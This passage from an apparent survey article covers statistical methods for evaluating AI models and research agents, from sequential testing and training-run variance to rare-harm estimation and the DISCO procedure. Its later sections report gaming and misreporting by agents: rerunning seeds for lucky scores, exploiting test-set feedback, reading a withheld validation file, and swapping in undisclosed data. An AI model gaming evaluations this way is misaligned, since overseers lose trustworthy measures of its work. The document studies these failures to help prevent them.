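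| Judge's predictions, Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the saving comes from using the judge's predictions and correcting them. A team that does this can pick prompts uniformly at random and lose little of the saving, which agrees with Hsu and Shekhar's results.

### How often SOLD was wrong

Zhou, Xie and Liu replayed eight real updates with an allowed error of 5%. Four were between question-answering systems, using sets of 3,019 and 1,938 questions with answers marked by people. The other four were between language models, using about 10,000 MMLU-Pro questions each, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers. No method made a wrong decision in 28,800 runs.

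In simulations of the hardest case, where the true change exactly equals the tolerance, SOLD made one wrong decision in 5,000 runs. Errors were rare partly because most runs labelled every prompt on which the versions might differ, and so measured the change exactly.

Savings are small when the change is close to the tolerance. In the question-answering tests where the correct decision was "improved", the change exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Labelling every question on which the answers differed would have taken only 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD used.

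A badly calibrated judge increases the number of labels needed but does not invalidate the test. When the simulated judge was severely overconfident, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels as a version that recalibrates the judge from the human labels collected so far. Across eight kinds of judge error, the methods made a total of 11 wrong decisions in 384,000 runs.

### Bayesian stopping rules

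A Bayesian team starts with a prior and revises it with each result. It can use what it learned from earlier candidates and stop when another batch would cost more than it is worth, as GittinsEval does. It can also say that an update has a 95% chance of being an improvement, which a confidence sequence does not allow. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) also cites the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for stopping does not affect a Bayesian conclusion.

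Frequentists object that repeated looks still produce false positives. With a flat prior, stopping once either method has a 97.5% probability of being better is almost the same as stopping at the first significant result of a 5% test. In the earlier table, stopping at the first significant result gave a false positive in 23% of runs with 100 looks. Bayesians reply that two methods are almost never exactly equal, and that the stated probabilities are right on average for candidates that resemble the prior.

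So the prior has to fit the candidates. Suppose a team believes that half its candidates are improvements of a known size and the rest are useless, and it declares an improvement when the probability reaches 95%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19. If only 10% of the candidates are really improvements, the correct probability at that point is about 68% rather than the 95% the team reports, and nearly a third of the declared improvements are false. Even with the wrong prior, each useless candidate has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 19, because the ratio is also a betting wealth.

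Pilditch's optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a rule that is less open to this objection. It stops when the interval for a model's score is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking, regardless of which model is ahead. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten answers per item, using 97% intervals and a target width of 5 points. Optstop would have skipped 57 to 97% of the answers. Its scores differed from those of the full run by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

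The full run used the same items, so this comparison can't show how close either score is to the true mean on new items. In a separate simulation with fixed sample sizes, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. This is probably because the intervals describe the average over the items tested, while the simulation compared them with the average over all possible items. The choice of items and the randomness of the answers contribute equally to the variance in this simulation, and an interval that accounts only for the randomness of the answers would contain the true value about 82% of the time. The simulation did not include repeated looks, so they did not cause the shortfall.

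When a model's success rate is below 1%, Optstop also multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop, to avoid stopping before a rare success appears. None of the nine settings triggered this rule, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. For the rule to cover rare harmful responses, a safety team would have to count those responses as successes. If safe responses were the successes, a model that gave them 99.5% of the time would not trigger it.

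### Screening 150 candidates

In the trials that measured errors, methods with a proven guarantee kept their error rates within the guaranteed limits, often far below them. The evidence on savings is less consistent, and the amount saved depends on the benchmark, the quality of the predictions and the size of the difference. Most of the trials used accuracy questions and either a single model, a pair of versions or a short leaderboard, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would perform in a long screen of safety interventions.

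SOLD's figures give a rough idea of how many labels such a screen would need. Zhou, Xie and Liu suggest e-BH for evaluating many updates. If the team instead wants a 5% limit on the chance of any wrong decision among 150 candidates, the wealth required in each test rises from 40 to 6,000, which takes about 2.4 times as many labels per candidate. In the simulations where every prompt needed a label, SOLD used between 128 and 1,535 per decision. At 2.4 times even the lower figure, 150 candidates would need about 45,000 human labels.

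It would take far fewer resources to search with the judge's scores alone and use SOLD only to compare the winner with the baseline. The pool of prompts for that comparison should be a confirmation sample, because SOLD's guarantee covers only the average over that pool.

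## Measurement studies: training randomness and rare harms

Comparing a winner with the baseline compares two particular models, however many labels a team uses. If the candidates are training methods, the winner is only one of the models its method could have produced. Training again with a different seed (the random number that fixes the chance elements of a run) gives another model with its own true mean. Testing the same model on more prompts can't average out that variation.

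### Variance between training runs

Suppose a team trains a method S times and scores each model on n new prompts. The models' true means vary around the method's mean with variance σ_run². Each score also has an error from the prompts, with variance σ_prompt²/n, where σ_prompt² is about p(1 − p) for pass-or-fail scores. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over S runs divides both by S:

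variance = σ_run²/S + σ_prompt²/(Sn).

More prompts per run reduce only the second term. With a single run, the variance can't fall below σ_run².

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in models with a billion parameters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took three base models pretrained on each of 25 datasets and gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The 150 resulting models each answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) 20 times. The rate at which models failed to refuse had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between base models trained on the same data, and 2.1 points between safety-training runs on the same base model. Randomness in the answers contributed only 0.15 points.

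A team that tries its methods on one base model faces the 2.1 points. For a method with a mean of 0.70, the standard error is then:

| Runs | New prompts per run | Total samples | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.7 |

With a single run, going beyond 2,000 prompts adds almost no precision. Five runs with 200 prompts each give a more precise estimate than one run with 20,000, and they use a twentieth of the samples.

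The formula assumes new prompts for each run. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents trained under 30 seeds per design, uses a model for the case where all runs share the same test items. The model separates items that are hard for every run from items that are hard only for some. Adding runs does not reduce the error from the first kind. If that kind accounts for three quarters of the prompt variance in the example, five runs on the same 200 prompts have a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 1.7. A paired comparison removes most of this shared error but not the variation between runs.

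### What elimination certifies

If two methods differ by 2 points on average and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, a team that trains each method once will get the better model from the worse method about 25% of the time. In those cases, successive elimination will almost certainly keep the worse method, given enough prompts. Its guarantee still holds because it only covers finding the better of the two trained models.

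If 150 methods are equally good, the best of their 150 models will be about 5.6 points better than average. This is a real difference between models, so it will show up again in a confirmation sample. A team that deploys that model keeps the gain, but should expect it to disappear if it publishes the method or applies it to its next model. Elimination on prompts alone can therefore show that a trained model is good, but not that the method behind it is. An agent can exploit this by rerunning a method until it gets a lucky score, as agents have done in automated alignment research.

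Chang and colleagues compared pretraining datasets using six models per dataset. When they compared two datasets using only one model from each, the order reversed 23.4% of the time. The datasets' means had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the error from using one model (3.44 points). So about half of a dataset's lead over the average, when measured with one model, should disappear when someone trains on it again. Using three base models per dataset reduced the error to 1.99 points.

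Other studies of safety fine-tuning find variation of a similar size or larger. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions, with five seeds per setting, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, changing the seed moved the harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82, though randomness in the answers contributed to that gap. Even so, fine-tuning on the human-written data made the model more harmful in every case. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defence against harmful fine-tuning differed by eight points in harmfulness before the attack, a gap as large as several of those between methods.

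Many published comparisons still rely on one run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset with a single seed each, and acknowledges that its intervals leave out most of the variation between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech models, recommends attributing a difference between two single-run results to the method only if it is at least 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the threshold is 5.8 points. The study estimated the standard deviation from six runs, so its recommended numbers of seeds are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data.

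### The cheapest mix of runs and prompts

Suppose a training run costs as much as c scored responses. Multiplying the variance by the total cost and minimising over n gives the best number of prompts per run:

n = (σ_prompt/σ_run) × √c.

In the example, σ_prompt/σ_run is about 22. If a run costs as much as 10,000 responses, the team should score each model on about 2,200 prompts. It then needs six runs to get a standard error of 1 point, at a total cost equal to 73,000 responses. With 200 prompts per run, it would need 15 runs and the total would rise to 153,000. With 20,000 prompts per run, it would need five runs and the total would be 150,000. It would need at least five runs even with unlimited prompts.

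### A training run as the sample

The earlier procedures still work for methods if the team counts each training run as one sample. For each run, the team trains a model with the method under a new seed, scores it on new prompts, and treats the average as a single score between 0 and 1. The expected value of that score is the method's mean, so the fair-draw condition holds.

Runs are scarce, and these procedures can need many of them because they allow for extremely unlucky results. Suppose every run beats the baseline by exactly 10 points. A betting test on the difference can multiply wealth by at most 1.1 per run, because it must allow for a run that scores 100 points worse than the baseline. It therefore needs 32 runs to reach a wealth of 20.

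A test that records only wins and losses is faster. The null hypothesis is that a new run, scored on new prompts, beats the baseline at most half the time. With a 50% stake, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5, so eight wins in a row are enough to reject it. Rejecting it shows that the method usually helps, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the improvement, a team could fix the number of runs in advance and assume normally distributed scores. Five runs with 2,200 prompts each would then give a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points.

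One of 150 candidates would need 20 wins in a row to reach the threshold of 3,000. The team would need far fewer training runs if it trained each candidate once, used prompts to eliminate weak models, and retrained only the finalists. Retraining the ten best candidates five times each would add 50 runs to the original 150. The final estimate must exclude each finalist's first-run score, because the team used that score to choose the finalists.

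### The Implementation Lottery

An idea also has to be implemented as a program before training can start. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had AI agents implement the same written ideas many times, making 3,048 attempts on 31 tabular classification tasks. The main experiment used 18 tasks with four ideas each, such as a rule for stopping training early. For each idea, they used five programs to choose a winner and twelve new ones to measure how the idea performs when an agent implements it again. They ran each program with three seeds.

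Programs for the same idea varied in accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Seeds mattered less here, since 69 to 83% of the programs that ran fully had the same accuracy under all three seeds.

Ning and colleagues chose the idea whose five programs had the highest mean, kept its best program, and compared that program with the new implementations. The table shows the average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points. "Bounded" agents had only four model calls, while "agentic" ones worked in a longer coding session.

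| | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Best program, data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Same program, final test data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New implementations of the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A fresh test set removes only part of the overstatement. The remaining gap between the chosen program and new implementations was 0.38 points for bounded agents (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 for agentic ones (0.05 to 1.12).

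A few tasks account for most of this gap, and the median gap was only about 0.03 points. Among agentic programs that an AI judge considered faithful to the idea, removing one task reduced the gap from 0.33 points to 0.01. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a selected program overstates its idea on average, but only weak evidence that it does so on a typical task. The study also found no clear evidence that averaging five programs picks better ideas than using one.

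The formula for the most efficient mix also applies to programs and seeds. By Ning and colleagues' estimates, for bounded agents a second seed is worthwhile only when writing a program takes about 13 times as long as running a seed, and for agentic ones the threshold is 9.5 times. The actual ratios were 2.6 and 3.7, so writing new programs and running one seed of each was a better use of time. A safety training run may take far longer than writing its code, which would make the ratio even lower and again favour a new program for each run if the claim is about the idea.

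### When every candidate shows zero failures

Some harms occur only once in thousands of responses. Suppose half of the 150 candidates cause a harm once in 1,000 responses and the other half once in 5,000. If each candidate is tested on 200 prompts, about 133 will show no failures and tie for first place. About three of the other 17 or so will come from the safer half, and a ranking would put those three below most of the more dangerous candidates.

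No allocation rule can help much, because there are no score differences to act on. In the first round of sequential halving, with 25 prompts each, nearly all candidates tie, so the choice of which to drop is close to random. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 5,000 takes about 5,000 prompts per candidate, or 750,000 in total. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take ten times as many prompts.

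By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The limit is about 1.5% after 200 prompts with no failures and 0.1% after 3,000. It remains valid if the team checks after every response, as long as it has seen no failure. Limits that hold for all 150 candidates at once use 8/n instead of 3/n.

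*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a harmful model would pass such a test. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
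| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Current benchmarks are therefore informative about common harms and nearly useless for very rare ones. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to set the limit, but detecting with 80% probability that a new method has halved the rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

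These figures assume independent prompts. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts tested, and Kaur found that two common benchmarks differ clearly from ordinary user requests.

The rule of three also applies to training runs. Suppose one run in ten produces a model with a serious fault that testing easily reveals. A team that trains once will miss the fault 90% of the time, however many prompts it uses. Five clean runs are still consistent with a fault rate of up to 45%, and bringing that limit below 10% takes 29.

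### Making rare failures easier to observe

A team can get more information from each sample by making failures more common in a controlled way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

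To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, then correct for the change with importance sampling. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the average weight of those answers is 0.0005, the original rate is 0.2 × 0.0005, or 1 in 10,000. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. But each candidate needs its own altered model, and the estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the harmful answers the original would give.

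Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare, severe responses without access to the model's internals. They find the prompts with the most severe responses, search near them for prompts with worse responses, and multiply the probabilities of passing each successive severity threshold. If 10% of responses pass the first threshold, 10% of those pass the second and 30% of those pass the last, the overall rate is 0.3%. The method needs a graded measure of severity, for which they used response length and repetitiveness. The rates are for an artificial distribution of prompts, so they can help compare models but do not estimate how often a failure will occur in use.

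### Failures that testing has not yet found

These methods all require the team to know which failure it is looking for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, instead put an anytime-valid upper limit on the probability that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. They test the hypothesis that this probability is still at least u by betting against it. The bettor's wealth grows when a session reveals nothing new and shrinks when it reveals a new type. The probability can only fall as the list of known failures grows, so past sessions can understate it only by chance.

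Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. The 95% limit held throughout 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new failure type was below 10%. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, the number of verified labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

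Li and colleagues stress that the method ignores how much harm a failure does. A failure too rare to appear in any feasible test could still do enormous damage, and sampling can't bound that damage. They also leave to future work the version needed to search among many candidates, which would divide sessions among several models until it could certify one as safe.

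## Controlled experiments with AI agents that search for findings

In the replay studies, people supplied the candidates and an algorithm only chose among them. An AI agent that also invents the candidates may produce mostly useless ones, and it can fit each new one to earlier scores. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a small experiment with such an agent. A coding agent had to pick 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. It had results from six models, and after each attempt it saw how accurately its method predicted each model from the other five. Over 34 attempts, the error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never received, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

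The agent had fitted its method to six models. A single withheld model provides little evidence about the size of the effect. But the contrast with Bertran and colleagues, whose agents overfitted very little, makes sense because those agents had at least 5,000 validation items.

### How many of an agent's findings are true

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often agents report patterns that do not exist. Their agents searched for general claims about a target model, such as "the model writes longer recipes for this dish in French than in English". The five tasks covered recipe length, answers without hedging words, cat colour in generated images, people's handedness in generated images, and completing mirror-image patterns.

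Nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate every reported finding with 100 new queries, and counted a finding as true if the replication gave a p-value of at most 0.05. They mainly estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) another way. A false finding's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false findings should have p-values above 0.5, and doubling the share of all findings with p-values above 0.5 estimates the FDR. The two measures mostly agreed on average. A weakness of both is that the agent that made a claim also wrote the queries that checked it.

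The first experiments tested five existing search methods, none of which runs a statistical test. The simplest asks the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive, called the investigator agent, uses a log of earlier queries and answers to choose the next queries. Averaged over all tasks, the methods had false discovery rates (FDRs) of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. For example, one image model's self-description led to the claim that the model often fails to complete dense patterns or patterns on coloured backgrounds, but in the replication it succeeded 99 times out of 100.

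Madras and colleagues then added a separate testing phase. The agent spent half its queries searching for hypotheses and the other half testing them. They made the final selection with e-BH, the procedure that uses e-values to limit the FDR. This brought the FDR close to the target of 0.1, although it was still 0.19 on the image tasks for the method based on self-description. They suspect that some hypotheses were too loosely worded to test properly. With the same total number of queries, the testing phase reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

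### Counting only the hypotheses tested

One likely reason for the loss is that e-BH needs the number of hypotheses, K, in advance. A budget of 900 queries in rounds of 30 allows up to 30 hypotheses, so a cautious team sets K to 30. Suppose the agent tests only 15 hypotheses because it returns to promising ones, and five of the 15 reach an e-value of 30. With a target of 0.1, five discoveries require e-values of at least 60 if K is 30, but only 30 if K is 15.

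The team can't wait and count the hypotheses at the end, because the agent could stop as soon as one passes with the count so far. Suppose the agent does this and every hypothesis is false. The first hypothesis needs an e-value of 10, the second 20, the third 30, and so on. A false hypothesis can reach these values with probabilities of up to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/30. Over 30 independent hypotheses, the chance of a false discovery can reach about 33% instead of 10%.

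DISCO, the algorithm that Madras and colleagues propose, allows the later count by restricting what the agent learns. It works as follows:

1. The agent chooses a hypothesis to test, either a new one or one it has tested before. It receives the earlier hypotheses, the number of rounds each has had, and a coarse label for the evidence: weak, moderate or strong. It never receives the target model's answers or the exact e-values.
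2. If the hypothesis is new, the software makes the agent commit to a statistical test before it writes any queries. Later rounds use the same test.
3. A separate model call, which receives no results, writes 20 to 50 new queries.
4. The target model answers, an AI grader scores the answers, and the test gives a p-value p. DISCO converts it to an e-value, κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
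5. DISCO freezes the hypothesis, so that the agent can't test it again, if its running e-value reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. In the experiments it also dropped any hypothesis whose e-value fell below 0.99.
6. When the queries run out, e-BH makes the final selection, with K equal to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 become e-values of 2.5, 5 and 5. Their product is 62.5, so the hypothesis counts as strong. A first p-value above about 0.26 gives an e-value below 0.99 and ends the test at once. DISCO therefore stops testing weak effects early, including some real ones.

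### The guarantee and its conditions

The proof treats lucky hypotheses separately. If no false hypothesis reaches the freezing limit, the labels are all the agent knew about the evidence. Once the labels are given, a false hypothesis's exact e-value is therefore unrelated to how many others the agent chose to test. The usual argument for e-BH then works with the observed count. Adding the chance that some false hypothesis does reach the limit gives

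FDR ≤ αE + K_max P,

where α is the level at which e-BH runs, E is the largest expected e-value of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the limit, K_max is the largest possible number of hypotheses, and P is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the limit.

In one setting listed by Madras and colleagues, α is 5%, K_max is 30, κ is 0.2 and the limit is 50. E is then 0.75 and P is 0.26%, so the bound is 3.75% plus 7.8% from lucky hypotheses, or about 11.6%. With κ = 0.5 and a limit of 200, the bound falls to 5.2%. More detailed labels can weaken the bound considerably. A setting with three labels instead of two has a bound of 28%, because a false hypothesis in the upper of its two unfrozen categories has a high expected e-value.

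After a run, DISCO can calculate an often tighter bound from the rounds it actually used, and the experiments relied on this bound. It limited the FDR to 0.1 unless a false hypothesis had reached 50, which had a probability of at most about 3% on average. Without that exception, the limit is about 0.13.

The guarantee also requires valid p-values with a known distribution under the null hypothesis. Each answer must depend only on its query, not on anything that happened earlier. A fixed model that answers new queries meets this condition.

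### What DISCO gained

The table compares DISCO with four alternatives. "Fixed count" is a similar search that sets K in advance. "Stop at 10" declares a discovery as soon as a running e-value reaches 10, without correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| Method | True findings, text | FDR, text | True findings, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.01 | 27% | 3.53 | 53% |
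| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.03 | 2% | 2.38 | 10% |
| Fixed count | 4.39 | 1% | 4.11 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0% | 6.92 | 1% |
| Stop at 10 | 7.86 | 1% | 5.92 | 1% |

DISCO made 62% more true discoveries than the fixed-count search on the text tasks and 68% more on the image tasks. The later count may not explain the whole gain, because DISCO also used a refinement that raises e-values before the final selection, which the proof for the fixed-count search does not include. On the mirror-image task, DISCO averaged 1.05 true discoveries, compared with 1.00 for the fixed-count search.

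Withholding the answers from the agent did not reduce the number of discoveries. Half of the DISCO runs gave the agent exact e-values and details of the answers, in exchange for a less favourable bound. On the text tasks, these runs averaged 5.28 true discoveries, compared with 8.94 for the runs with coarse labels. On the image tasks, the two variants were about equal.

Stopping at 10 did about as well as DISCO, although it has no theoretical guarantee of controlling the FDR. It worked because the agents proposed many true hypotheses. Each false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. Suppose the search finds every true hypothesis. If 15 of 30 hypotheses are true, about 9% of its discoveries are false at worst, but if only 5 of 150 are true, up to 74% are false. Madras and colleagues also ran simulations in which real patterns were sparse, and there stopping at 10 exceeded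 its FDR target while DISCO stayed below it. A search for alignment methods could easily resemble the sparse case.

### From behaviours to interventions

Several parts of DISCO would work in a search for safety interventions. A team could decide how to compare a candidate with the baseline before scoring it, choose the prompts using a process that has no access to results, and give the agent only coarse labels. The team could also cap the number of rounds per candidate and log every candidate tested.

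The main difference is that DISCO studies a single fixed model. Testing a new hypothesis takes a few dozen queries, whereas testing a new intervention usually requires a training run, which yields only one of the models the method could have produced. If the agent revises an intervention, it becomes a new candidate, and its evidence has to start again from 1. Madras and colleagues leave both modified hypotheses and reused data as open problems.

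DISCO's count is also hard to combine with paired comparison. If all candidates share the same prompts and baseline answers, a lucky draw affects all their results together, and the proof no longer applies. e-BH with a fixed K remains valid under this dependence. In the earlier betting example, doubling K required only about nine more decisive prompts per candidate, so a team that has already paid for 150 training runs would lose little by setting K high.

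The effects in these experiments were also large. Each hypothesis got at most 150 queries, in three rounds of up to 50. One verified finding was that an image model completed stacked symbols correctly 70% of the time, against a benchmark of 90%. Detecting a three-point improvement in safety from an intervention would take far more samples.

### Systems that choose by test score

DISCO keeps results away from the part of the system that decides what to test next, but many research agents do not. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects from the first idea to the written paper. In both, a language model with access to the test results scores the finished experiments to decide which to develop or report.

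Luo and colleagues invented a classification task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. Each system chose a candidate 200 times under each condition.

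| Validation rank of the chosen candidate | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. Both systems used them, and AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the best test score and the worst validation score almost half the time. The experiment covers only two systems running on 2025 models, and validation and test scores would rarely conflict so completely in practice. But the cause is a design decision that a better language model would not necessarily correct.

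Picking the best of five equally good candidates by test score inflates the winner's score by about 1.16 standard errors on average, so the inflation is larger on smaller tests. For a true mean of 0.70, it is about half a percentage point on the 10,000 test items in this experiment and nearly four points on a safety test with 200 prompts.

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels at random, which limits the accuracy a system can reach without cheating to about 80 or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

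Such problems are hard to detect from a paper. An AI auditor that read only the papers identified selection by test score with 53.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, but reached 70% when it also had the logs and code. Few outsiders could run the check with logs and code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 67% disclose how they selected results, but only 38% release random seeds or execution logs. The 67% figure is approximate because two coders agreed on it for only six of ten systems.

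### Building the rules into the software

Sargsyan argued in 2025 that the software around an agent should keep test data separate and correct for multiple testing, rather than relying on the agent to follow instructions to do so. In the design described earlier, the software updates the error budget at every test, gives each hypothesis its own validation data, and chooses the statistical test. This error control reduced the FDR from 41% to 1.1% in the simulation of 2,000 hypotheses. The simulation assumed valid p-values, so it tested the error control but not the agent's experiments.

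A second experiment directly compared instructions with enforcement. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write optimisation code and told it where the validation file was. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and encouraged the use of any data available, all 99 working programs tried to read the file. No program tried under an ordinary prompt. All 99 attempts succeeded when instructions were the file's only protection, but none succeeded in a sandbox that did not contain the file. The sandbox is a separate component that Sargsyan's main software does not yet use.

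Fixing the statistical test in advance prevents another common error, which is choosing an unsuitable test. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains an agent to test hypotheses correctly, describes a case in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a data set but applied linear regression anyway, and so reported a false discovery. Sargsyan's software uses a permutation test on held-out examples. In 4,000 trials with no real effect, this test gave a false positive 4.9% of the time at the 5% significance level.

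Statistical error control does not prevent every mistake. An agent can choose a baseline that almost any method would beat, or write code that runs but implements the wrong idea. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of research agents, reports that bugs can also inflate validation scores. A difference caused by any of these problems can pass the statistical test because it is real in the data, but it does not support the agent's claim.

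### Leads and certified findings

The losses above support the objection that strict control discards useful leads. In Sargsyan's simulation, uncorrected testing found about 128 of the 200 real effects, while the controlled procedure found about 58. An agent that drops a weak early result can also miss a better idea that the result would have led to.

The usual reply is to give exploration and certification separate budgets. The agent can follow any lead during the search, and strict thresholds apply only to what it reports as established. In the simulation, uncorrected testing produced 218 leads, 90 of them false. If the team retested all 218 with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, on enough fresh data to detect 90% of the real effects, it would confirm about 115 real effects and two or three false ones. That is twice as many real effects as the controlled procedure found, and only 11% of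 the hypotheses need the larger tests.

The testing phase that reduced true discoveries by 36% had a separate budget, which took half the queries away from the search. DISCO found more with the same total because its queries served both search and testing. The separate testing phase lost a smaller share of true discoveries when the search was good. For the investigator agent on the text tasks, the loss was 24%, while the share of false findings fell from 27% to 2%. The hypotheses that failed certification could still be used as leads for a later search.

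The case for separating exploration from certification is stronger for interventions because validation data are scarce. If 6,000 held-out examples are split evenly among 150 candidates, each candidate gets 40, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If the agent explores on other data and the team certifies only ten finalists, each finalist gets 600.

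## Records of automated alignment research

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 record how automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, train and score alignment methods in a loop, choose the best method in practice. In both, the software hid the correct answers from the agents but returned a score after every submission, so the test that measured progress also guided the search.

### Nine agents and one test set

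Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

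Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. They could submit unlimited predictions for the test set, which made it in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme case, an agent trained models under many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also found other ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Only a very strict cap, of about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, stopped this.

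Luck alone can't explain the result. Dividing by the gap magnifies noise, and with a gap of 20 points and 1,000 test items, the score would have a standard error of about 0.06. The best of 300 equally good submissions would then look about 0.18 better than it is, about a quarter of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. Learning from the scores can inflate a score more. Blum and Hardt's majority vote works on tests that, like this one, have two possible labels per item and return a score for every submission.

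Transfer to new data is therefore better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method worked on both. NeuronFeed, a news site, gives its scores as 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding, compared with around 0.2 for most of the hand-tuned baselines. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relies on the strong model's predictions before training, which are much weaker on code.

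A new data set was a stricter test than harder problems from the same field. When agents worked directly on mathematics and coding, some of their methods exploited patterns in the data and still scored well on the harder problems.

Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and tried it in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the true effect could be a small gain or none. The 0.5-point estimate is probably a little too high because it comes from the best of several configurations. The method depends on the model's own preferences, which they suspect they extracted poorly.

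### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

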